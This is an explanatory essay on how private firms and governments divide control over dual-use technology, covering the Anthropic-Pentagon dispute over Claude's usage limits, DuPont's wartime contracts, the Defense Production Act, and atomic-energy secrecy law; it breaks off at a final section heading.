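# How private firms and governments have divided control over dual-use technology

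## Dual-use technology and the kinds of control over it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Private firms often invent, make or run it, governments want it, and the two have long argued over who controls it. A recent example is the dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pentagon officials told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February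 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon's secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from covered government systems. The resulting litigation was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

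That quarrel was about what a customer may do with a product it already has. Control over a technology also involves several other decisions, and different parties can make them.

### What counts as dual-use

The working definitions of dual-use technology come from export law. The main US rules on exporting dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers any item with both civil and military uses and expressly includes software and technology. Both definitions depend on what an item can be used for, even if its inventor had only civilian customers in mind.

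Read literally, the term "dual-use technology" covers lorries and tinned food, so governments work from lists. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the ten categories on the American list, which run from nuclear items through electronics, computers and telecommunications to space vehicles.

Whether an item is classed as dual-use or as a weapon can depend on the wording of a contract. The United States keeps a separate Munitions List for military articles, and one entry covers experimental guns above .50 calibre that the Pentagon has funded. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a gun falls outside that entry if the Pentagon's contract identifies it as a development for both civil and military applications.

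The definition should also include intelligence uses, although the export rules put less weight on them. Governments care about telephone networks and encryption programs mainly because these affect which communications their agencies can read.

### Five decisions about one satellite

A company planning a communications satellite might expect to sell capacity to broadcasters and internet providers, and a navy might want some for its ships.

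If left alone, the company's directors will decide whether to develop the satellite, and with what features, based on likely sales. A government can shift their decision by paying for features no broadcaster would want, such as resistance to jamming. It can also try to take the decision away from them by ordering or forbidding production.

Control over who may buy is separate, and both the company and the government have some of it. The company can refuse to sell to the navy, and the government can stop a sale the company wants to make. Telecommunications and space vehicles are both on the American control list, so a foreign buyer may have to wait for an export licence.

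If the navy leases satellite capacity, sailors can write home over the link and officers can steer armed drones over it, and the satellite works the same way in both cases. The lease may set no limits on use beyond the general law, or the company may have a usage policy, a written list of uses that its customers agree to avoid. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept what is often called an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

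Another kind of control is operation, which includes holding the satellite in position, sharing out its power and maintaining its software. Whoever does this can usually switch off the navy's beam. The operator need not be the owner. For example, a US statute reproduced by GovInfo makes it policy to encourage commercial firms to use Army ammunition plants that the government owns and contractors run. Operation also affects how easily a company can enforce a restriction on use. A company that operates its own satellite can cut off a customer who breaks the lease. If the navy buys the satellite and operates it, the company has to rely on the navy's promise and can perhaps sue if the navy breaks it.

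The remaining decision is who may know how the product works. The company may keep its designs and source code from the navy as trade secrets. The government may forbid the company to publish them or show them to foreign engineers. Because software and technology count as dual-use items, emailing a drawing can require a licence, just as shipping parts can.

In the Anthropic dispute, different parties controlled these decisions. Anthropic had developed Claude and knew how it had trained it. The military used a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that the usage policy for that work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means and could not directly see what the military did with the model. The company therefore had most of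 the knowledge and a contractual say over use, but it could not intervene once the model was running in a national security system. A satellite company with the same restriction in its lease would be in a much stronger position if it ran its own control room.

### From arsenals to commercial suppliers

A government that makes its own weapons controls all five decisions. The United States initially aimed for something close to this. In 1794 Congress authorised President Washington to establish national arsenals so that the new Army would have domestically produced arms. In 1920, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act*, Congress went further and required the Secretary of War to have the Army's supplies made in government-owned factories or arsenals, so long as this was economical. That requirement remains in the current US Code, as published by GovInfo, but private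 corporations now manufacture the great bulk of the Army's materiel. The condition that government production be economical gives officials ample room to buy from them.

Control divides differently when a contractor builds to a military specification. The firm owns the factory and employs the engineers. Officials specify what the product must do, often pay for the research behind it, and may be the only customers who can lawfully buy it. The firm can negotiate the price or decline the job, but it has little other leverage because it has no civilian version to sell instead, and the officials who wrote the specification already know a good deal about what the product contains.

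This arrangement suited a period when the state paid for most research. Marcy Gallo's *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, an analysis for Congress, attributes 69% of the world's research and development spending in 1960 to the United States, and 36% to American defence research alone. A firm that wanted to do advanced work in electronics or aviation in those years had good reason to seek the Pentagon as a customer.

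The division of control changes again when a firm sells the state a product it already sells to other customers. The firm has chosen the features using private money and with those customers in mind, and its lawyers have drafted the terms for the public. Claude is one such product. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was a looser version of the commercial one, permitting uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a thesis that models the dealings between states, firms and researchers, describes the general shift in which global corporations with commercial incentives have replaced state-funded laboratories and nationally rooted firms as the drivers of strategic technologies.

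Research spending helps date the shift. The figures below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal body that tracks this spending. The earlier figures appear in, or are derived from, *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), and the 2024 estimate is based on *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Universities, charities and state governments account for the remainder.

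| Year | Federal share of US research funding | Business share |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 53% | 44% |
| 1964 | 67% | 31% |
| 1980 | 48% | 49% |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% |
| 2010 | 31% | 61% |
| 2022 | 18% | 75% |
| 2024 (estimate) | 19% | 75% |

The federal share of U.S. research and development funding peaked in 1964, and business overtook it in 1980. The business share fell between 2000 and 2010, then recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2021) attributes the fall in the federal share to faster growth in business spending. As a share of gross domestic product, however, federal funding also fell, from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, while business funding tripled from 0.86% to 2.59%.

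Federal research funding now gives officials little influence over what companies develop. Of the $142 billion that the federal government spent on research in 2023 (in 2017 dollars), $27 billion went to work performed by businesses, according to NCSES. Businesses spent roughly $575 billion of their own money on research that year.

These totals cover all research, including drugs and cars, so they do not directly measure who pays for dual-use technology, and the state may still be the main funder in particular fields. NCSES also warns that some firms changed how they report research in 2023, which makes the last row less comparable with those above it. Paying for research is also only one route to control. A government that contributed nothing to a product can still license its export, classify the knowledge behind it or pass a law about its use. But it can no longer settle most of these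 matters in the specification, as it could when it was the customer from the start, and must instead bargain with firms or compel them.

The older arrangements continue alongside the new one. The Army still has arsenals, and the Pentagon still orders warships and missiles to its own requirements. A single ministry may deal with all three kinds of supplier at once, and its officials may expect a software company to defer to them as a shipyard does.

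### Conditions on participation and conditions on use

A firm that objects to something a government does can set two kinds of conditions. Conditions on participation cover the firm's own part in a project, including what it will build, where its staff will work, and whether it will bid. Conditions on use cover what the government does with the product.

The satellite company might lease capacity to the navy but refuse to post its engineers on warships. This is a condition on the company's participation, and the navy can still train its own technicians and sail where it likes. If the company instead leases the capacity on the understanding that nobody will use it to guide weapons, the condition is on the navy's conduct, and it applies even when no company employee is involved. One way to tell the two kinds of condition apart is to ask whose actions the condition restricts. If it restricts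 the firm's own people, it is a condition on participation.

Much of the argument over Anthropic concerns this difference. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses", because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they may do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the government's case more broadly in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Blanche's phrase combines two decisions, who operates the technology and what it may be used for. Anthropic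 wanted a promise about use and was not operating anything in the Pentagon's systems. Thayer's concern still applies, since a promise can bind the military even if the company has no technical means of enforcing it, and two parties can interpret "mass surveillance" differently during an operation. But a written limit is at least known in advance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never tried to restrict its technology ad hoc.

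The distinction between conditions on use and conditions on participation is not sharp, because almost any condition on use can be reworded as one on participation. For example, "you may not guide weapons over our satellite" becomes "we will not take part in guiding weapons". How convincing the second version sounds depends largely on who operates the product. If the company's controllers must route every signal, they are taking part. If the customer runs a finished product on its own equipment, the company takes part only by having made and sold it. Some people think that is enough to make a supplier responsible, and the wording of a contract cannot settle whether they are right.

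Safety reasons make this distinction even harder to draw. A manufacturer that tells a customer its product is unfit for some job is giving technical advice, and few would call that interference. Amodei defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare partly by saying that Claude could not yet do such work reliably. The limit on surveillance was also partly technical, since Anthropic thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. But it also rested on the view that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law, which is a judgement about public policy. A customer can test a claim about reliability and accept the risk if it disagrees, but a contractual ban removes that choice even if the customer's engineers turn out to be right.

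Both kinds of condition depend on whether another firm can supply what the first will not. If several can, the government loses some time and money when one declines. If none can, declining can stop a project as surely as a ban on use would, and the freedom to walk away that Thayer grants becomes much more powerful than it sounds. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. At the same meeting he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would have ended its participation. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and, less clearly, force firms to accept them. That would have made Anthropic's participation compulsory, and a firm that cannot decline the work has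 very little with which to bargain over use.

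## Wartime production: negotiated conditions, compulsory orders and seizure

### DuPont's terms

DuPont began as a Delaware gunpowder maker in 1802, and by the First World War governments needed its powder badly enough to accept its prices. Early in the war, France agreed to pay more than twice what the US government had been paying. According to Financial History (2017), France had to pay half up front and another 30% when the powder reached the dry house, so it financed most of the new plant and DuPont risked only its working capital. Other Allied governments signed similar contracts in 1915 and 1916.

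Officials in Washington wanted the same capacity in 1917, but for less money. They ordered DuPont to start work at Old Hickory, near Nashville, on what the Nashville Public Library (2017) describes as the world's largest smokeless-powder plant. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, then halted the contract because he thought DuPont would earn too much from it. Some politicians also disliked giving one firm so much work, which led DuPont to abandon its plans for another site in West Virginia, according to *January 17, 1918*, a short history from the state's public broadcaster, WVPB. The War Department hired a New York engineering firm to build there instead, and the plant, at Nitro, had been partly operating for only a week when the war ended.

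DuPont eventually built Old Hickory. The War Department paid the construction costs of about $83 million and, according to the Tennessee Virtual Archive, DuPont received $1. Workers broke ground on 8 March 1918, and the plant was running within five months, as the Science History Institute's *Old Hickory* (1919) records. The government's attempt to manage without DuPont produced very little powder, although the comparison is rough because the two projects were not identical.

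DuPont had made 40% of the smokeless powder the Allies used, and after the war critics called it and other arms makers "merchants of death", even though the company had worked for a dollar at Old Hickory. A bestselling book used the phrase as its title in 1934, and that year a Senate committee began questioning arms makers about their wartime profits.

DuPont's managers still had this in mind in 1942, when General Leslie Groves asked them to join the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Groves wanted the company to design, build and run the reactors and separation plants to produce plutonium. *DuPont Company*, a history published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, describes the negotiation. On 31 October Groves told company officials that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. DuPont sent some of its best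 engineers to spend a week reviewing the research. On 10 November its executives reported that, even if every assumption turned out well, the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor. But they did not refuse, and on 1 December Groves issued a letter of intent.

Under the contract that followed, the government reimbursed DuPont's costs and paid it a fixed fee of one dollar. DuPont would return any profit, and the government alone would own any resulting patents. In exchange, the government indemnified the company against any losses or liabilities, an important protection for a firm that had never handled a nuclear chain reaction. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the project, which left the Chicago scientists who had done the research in a subordinate role. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, said DuPont did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war.

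DuPont's terms covered its finances, its liability, its authority over the work and its departure from the project, but gave it no say in how the Army would use the plutonium. The definitive contract did not name the product. According to Hagley Library's archival guide, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, a separate "Top Secret Letter" explained the contract's coded terms. Plutonium from Hanford, the plant DuPont built in Washington State, was used in the Trinity test in July 1945 and in the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August.

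DuPont kept its word about leaving. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford and agreed to stay only until 31 October 1946. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, pleaded with Carpenter to continue, but Carpenter declined. General Electric took over, and Hanford went on making plutonium until 1988. The government lost a contractor it valued, but DuPont's exit did not reduce the supply of bomb material for long, if at all.

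In May 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had succeeded the Manhattan Project, asked DuPont to consider building new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's president, wanted full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was important to national security. According to OSTI's dates, the commission first approached DuPont before the Korean War began on 25 June, although Hagley Library says that the war brought the company back.

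The financial terms were the same as for Hanford. TIME reported in 1950 that DuPont would receive a dollar, recover its costs and hand over all patents and discoveries. DuPont had collected its dollar for Hanford only the month before, because the government had taken so long to close that contract. Greenewalt told stockholders that the company had not wanted the new job. Besides the "merchant of death" label, DuPont was worried about three antitrust suits that the Justice Department was pursuing to break it up, while another part of the government was asking it to take on more work. Greenewalt could show critics Truman's letter, but DuPont gained no influence over the hydrogen bombs that the plant would supply. This time the company stayed until April 1989.

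### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 in response to the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The act let the president order defense work from private firms instead of negotiating for it. Title I contains these compulsory powers. Title III lets the government offer loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII defines terms and lets the government demand information.

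The mildest power in Title I is the priority order, or rated order, which puts a government purchase ahead of a firm's other work. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a week and has promised the first 100 to a hospital builder, then 200 to an irrigation company, then 100 to a brewery. The navy then places a priority order for 200 pumps, due at the end of week 3.

| Customer | Pumps | Finished without the navy's order | Finished with it |
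|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital builder | 100 | End of week 1 | End of week 1 |
| Navy | 200 | – | End of week 3 |
| Irrigation company | 200 | End of week 3 | End of week 5 |
| Brewery | 100 | End of week 4 | End of week 6 |

The hospital builder loses nothing, because the federal rules require a firm to rearrange its schedule only as far as it must to meet the navy's date. The other two customers each wait an extra two weeks. If the irrigation company's contract entitles it to $50 per pump for each week of delay, its claim comes to 200 × 2 × $50, or $20,000. The factory can answer that the Act protects firms from damages for complying with an order, so the irrigation company bears the loss while the factory sells 200 more pumps than it expected. The factory must also pass the priority down to its own suppliers, so a foundry that has never dealt with the navy may have to cast housings for the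 navy's pumps before it fills other orders.

The government regularly uses priority orders under the Defense Production Act for defence purchases, including software. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this power the Act's workhorse but regards the other Title I powers as much less settled.

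One of these is the power to "require acceptance and performance" of a contract. The president can make the pump factory accept a navy order for pumps, even if it has only sold to farmers and brewers and does not want to supply the navy. Officials and lawyers disagree about whether the president can also make it produce something new, such as torpedo parts. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think the president can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The implementing regulation partly supports him, since it lets a firm reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

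Allocation goes further because it lets the government decide how to divide a product among everyone who wants it. Officials might reserve 40 of the factory's 100 weekly pumps for hospitals and leave its ordinary customers to compete for the rest. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise barely used the power since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

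Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) sets one explicit limit on the president's powers. Before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I generally, but in the statute they apply only to control of the civilian market. For an ordinary priority order, the president need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A firm that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

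### Seizure and the steel case

Under all of these orders the owner still runs the factory, but in a seizure the government takes over. The US government seized businesses in both world wars, often because of a labour dispute. In 1918 the War Department took over the revolver maker Smith & Wesson after the company defied a ruling by the National War Labor Board. In June 1941 President Roosevelt sent troops to North American Aviation's plant in California to end a strike. The Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in 1942 because its management was producing too few aircraft. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he refused to obey a labour board order about his company's union.

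Seizure was usually temporary, and the existing managers often stayed on under a government representative. It let officials control operations without buying the business, though it could still be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal company's property when it seized the mine in 1943, and owed the company for losses caused by a wage increase the government had ordered.

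Truman attempted the most famous seizure in April 1952, during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. It also held that being commander-in-chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

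The Defense Production Act then contained a power to requisition property, but the government had not used it, telling the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, made Congress's position the main test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against what Congress has decided. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group.

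*Youngstown* limits what a president can do alone but leaves Congress free to authorise seizures, which it has mostly chosen not to do. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953, along with the powers over wages, prices and labour disputes. A separate provision from the 1948 Selective Service Act, still in force, allows the president to order goods for the armed forces from a plant capable of making them, and to take possession of the plant if the owner refuses, in return for fair compensation. Congress wrote it for physical "articles or materials" from a plant or mine, so it would be an awkward basis for taking over a software service.

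### Who pays when a compelled product causes harm

Hercules, a chemical company that a court had split from DuPont in a 1912 antitrust case, had no written indemnity like DuPont's. In the 1960s the government used the Defense Production Act to order Agent Orange, a herbicide for use in Vietnam, from Hercules and other manufacturers, and prescribed the formula. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses later sued the manufacturers, largely because the law barred them from suing the government for injuries connected with their military service. The companies settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid nearly $19 million.

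Hercules and a smaller manufacturer, Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to repay them. They argued that a buyer who dictates specifications implicitly promises that they are sound, and that a government that forces a firm to produce something implicitly agrees to cover the consequences. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that specifications carry a promise that a contractor following them can make an acceptable product, but said this promise does not cover lawsuits by third parties years later. The Court also could not infer an open-ended promise to indemnify, because federal law generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. It held that the Act's protection against damages gives a firm a defence when someone sues, but does not promise to reimburse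 a firm that pays anyway.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the companies should at least have had the chance to prove their case. The government had compelled production and controlled the design, and the parties might have understood at the time that the government would bear the unusual risks. This seems the fairer view of Hercules's case. The majority's view better protects Congress's control over spending, because an implied indemnity could leave taxpayers with a bill of any size that Congress had not approved.

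Manufacturers have had somewhat better protection since 1988, when the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a military contractor can often avoid liability for a design defect if it followed reasonably precise government specifications. Officials can also grant an express indemnity for unusually hazardous work. But the firm must obtain the indemnity before doing the work, and a firm under a compulsory order cannot threaten to refuse the work, as DuPont could in 1942.

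### Applying the Act to an AI model

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on how they trained and tested large models, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. That order relied on Title VII, which covers information gathering. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, he was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein argues that the strength of Hegseth's legal position depended on exactly what he demanded.

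In the simplest case, a priority order would put the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of other customers' requests, just as a pump maker would fill the navy's order before a brewery's. The dispute was over the Pentagon's wish to use Claude for things that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited, not over priority. The Pentagon could get the same model without the contractual limits, or it could have Anthropic retrain the model so that it would no longer refuse.

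The government's best argument for the first demand is that only the terms of sale would change. The model would have the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds) and the same abilities. The allocation power lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which is broad enough to cover a supplier's terms. This power suits the government better than a priority order, because the regulations let a firm reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the firm's regularly established terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

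Anthropic's best reply is that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. It offers no customer a version of Claude without restrictions on use, so the government would be demanding a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the president compel one. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants an agency vast powers, would support this argument. A court could also read "conditions" in the allocation power narrowly, to cover matters such as quantities and delivery dates.

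Charlie Bullock, another analyst Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, and later evidence strengthens that view. The California court recorded that the restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had already loosened them once for the Pentagon, so they look more like negotiable terms than part of the product. However, the court was deciding a different issue, and a company's agreement to relax some limits does not mean it has offered to sell without any.

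Anthropic has the stronger case on forced retraining. A model retrained to remove its refusals is much easier to describe as a new product. Anthropic's engineers would have to make it, and the company could cite Baker's point that Congress never clearly required firms to supply what they do not ordinarily make. It could also argue that its training choices are a form of expression, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from making it build a model that expresses values the company rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

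The government's best textual argument is that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could arguably cover retraining Claude. The government would also have a stronger starting position than the FBI had when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, because the FBI relied on a general procedural statute, while the Act expressly grants a power to compel. But this definition does not settle whether the president can order a company to develop something it objects to. Retraining would be considerably harder to defend in court than the other demand.

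Taking the existing model and striking out the restrictions would be easier for the Pentagon to justify legally than demanding a retrained one, but it could leave Anthropic more exposed to liability if Claude failed in a use that the company had warned against. If Anthropic retrained a model to detailed government specifications and the result harmed someone, the company could try the defence from *Boyle*. That defence would probably be weaker if the Pentagon only struck out the restrictions, because the design would still be Anthropic's. After *Hercules*, Anthropic could not assume that the government would repay it in either case.

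Hegseth then excluded Anthropic rather than compelling it, so these arguments went untested. Refusing to obey an order would have been a crime, and Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, perhaps within days. The threat alone could also have persuaded Anthropic to settle. Baker notes that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage to get a result. But this threat was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's other threat at the same meeting, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation would have implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while a compulsory order would have implied that the military needed it.

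### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it. These provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended them to 30 September 2026.

As that date approached, Congress postponed the Act's expiry by ten weeks, to 11 December 2026, through a stopgap spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). The administration has continued to use the Act. In October, the president formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In early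 December, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) set out procedures for the department to issue its own priority and allocation orders.

The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 2031, and narrow Title I. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the president could use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill.

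The new conditions would rule out a Title I order unconnected to an emergency, which might have made Hegseth's threat less credible. They might not have stopped him for long, because the president declares national emergencies. The bill also leaves open whether a firm must supply a product it has never made, which was the main legal uncertainty in Anthropic's case.

If Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December, Title I lapses too, but the protection for firms that complied with earlier orders is permanent. A president who wanted to compel an AI company would then need another statute, because *Youngstown* rules out ordering it on his own authority.

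## State monopoly and secrecy orders over technical knowledge

The Defense Production Act leaves factories and inventions in private hands, even when officials decide who gets the output. Congress took much more control over atomic energy. In 1946 it made the government the owner of fissionable material and the plants that produced it, abolished some patent rights in the field, and restricted information even before any official had seen it.

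### Patents in the Manhattan Project

The government began with patents. In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed that control over the atomic project be exercised through patents as far as possible, according to the official history compiled by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the project. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so a government that owned the patents on reactors and separation plants could decide who built them after the war.

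Officials renegotiated the project's older contracts to get those patents, replacing the "long-form" patent clause with a "short-form" one and backdating the change. Under the long form, a contractor chose whether to patent what its staff invented. If it did, it kept the patent and gave the government a licence for military use. Under the short form, a government contracting officer decided whether to apply and who would own the result. A few firms, including DuPont and General Electric, obtained exceptions. By the end of 1946 the patent staff had logged about 5,600 inventions and approved some 2,100 for patent applications.

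Inventors outside the project were harder to deal with. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had discovered in 1934 that slowing neutrons down made them far better at producing nuclear reactions, and they held an American patent on the process, which reactors depended on. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes how officials promised compensation during the war but did not pay it. The Atomic Energy Commission then used the 1946 law to argue that it owed nothing. It paid $300,000 in 1953, far less than the sum first agreed and eighteen years after the inventors first applied for a patent.

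### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make it in significant amounts. Private firms could run those plants only as contractors, as General Electric did at Hanford. A mining company could own uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it after mining it.

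The act also banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for compensation. For other atomic inventions, the commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and license it to anyone it chose, at a royalty the commission set. At a hearing on the bill, a senator asked whether someone might make the greatest invention in the field and get no award. Captain Robert Lavender, who had run the wartime patent office, replied that this would happen only if the inventor turned down what the government offered.

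The most unusual part of the act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission cleared for publication. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, whereas an ordinary military secret becomes one only when an official decides to classify it. A university physicist who worked out a better way to separate uranium isotopes in 1947, with no government money or contact, would have held restricted data as soon as the calculation was finished. Passing it on could be a crime, and the most serious offences carried the death penalty.

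Courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally apply this rule to people who have never had access to official secrets. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work that Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

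### What the 1954 act returned to private firms

By 1954 the main reason for a monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and both were building reactors to generate electricity. American utilities and manufacturers wanted to enter the business, and President Eisenhower wanted them to. His "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 proposed sharing nuclear materials for peaceful uses. It also helped create an export market in which foreign governments, according to Turchetti, spent at least $20 billion over the next decade.

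The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and operate reactors under a federal licence. It narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, though the Atomic Energy Commission could still force the owners of some important new patents to license them. Firms could also apply for permits to see restricted data relevant to civilian power. The government still owned the reactor fuel, which firms had to lease until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

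Permission alone did not bring firms in, because they feared that one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to cover $500 million of it. Congress thus gave reactor builders, before any accident, the kind of indemnity that Hercules later failed to persuade the Supreme Court to infer.

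The rule on information changed least. Weapon designs and methods of enriching uranium are still restricted from the moment someone thinks of them, so a private firm can own a nuclear power station but may not freely publish what its engineers learn about enriching uranium for fuel.

### How a secrecy order works

The government has a narrower power over inventions outside atomic energy. Congress let the Commissioner of Patents keep inventions secret during both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made that power permanent.

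Suppose an engineer with no government funding applies for a patent on a radio that is hard to jam. Patent Office staff screen the application. If they think disclosure might harm national security, they show it to the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or another agency that the president has designated for this purpose. If the head of that agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order.

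Under a secrecy order, the engineer needs the government's permission to publish the design, describe it to anyone who did not already know of it, or apply for a patent abroad. The patent office keeps examining the application but will not grant the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the responsible agency can have it renewed every year without limit. An order in force during a war or declared national emergency continues until some months after the war or emergency ends.

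The engineer can appeal the order to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation from the agency that requested it. If the agency thinks $200,000 would be fair and the engineer wants more, the agency can pay up to 75% of its figure, or $150,000, and the engineer can sue for the rest. To win, the engineer has to prove losses on a product that nobody was allowed to sell openly. Anyone who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

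The Patent Office had 5,784 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2017 fiscal year and about 6,000 by the early 2020s, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The totals build up over decades because agencies renew old orders. The power also has a large gap because it applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. The office does not screen a design that an engineer publishes in a journal instead.

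### The NSA and academic cryptographers

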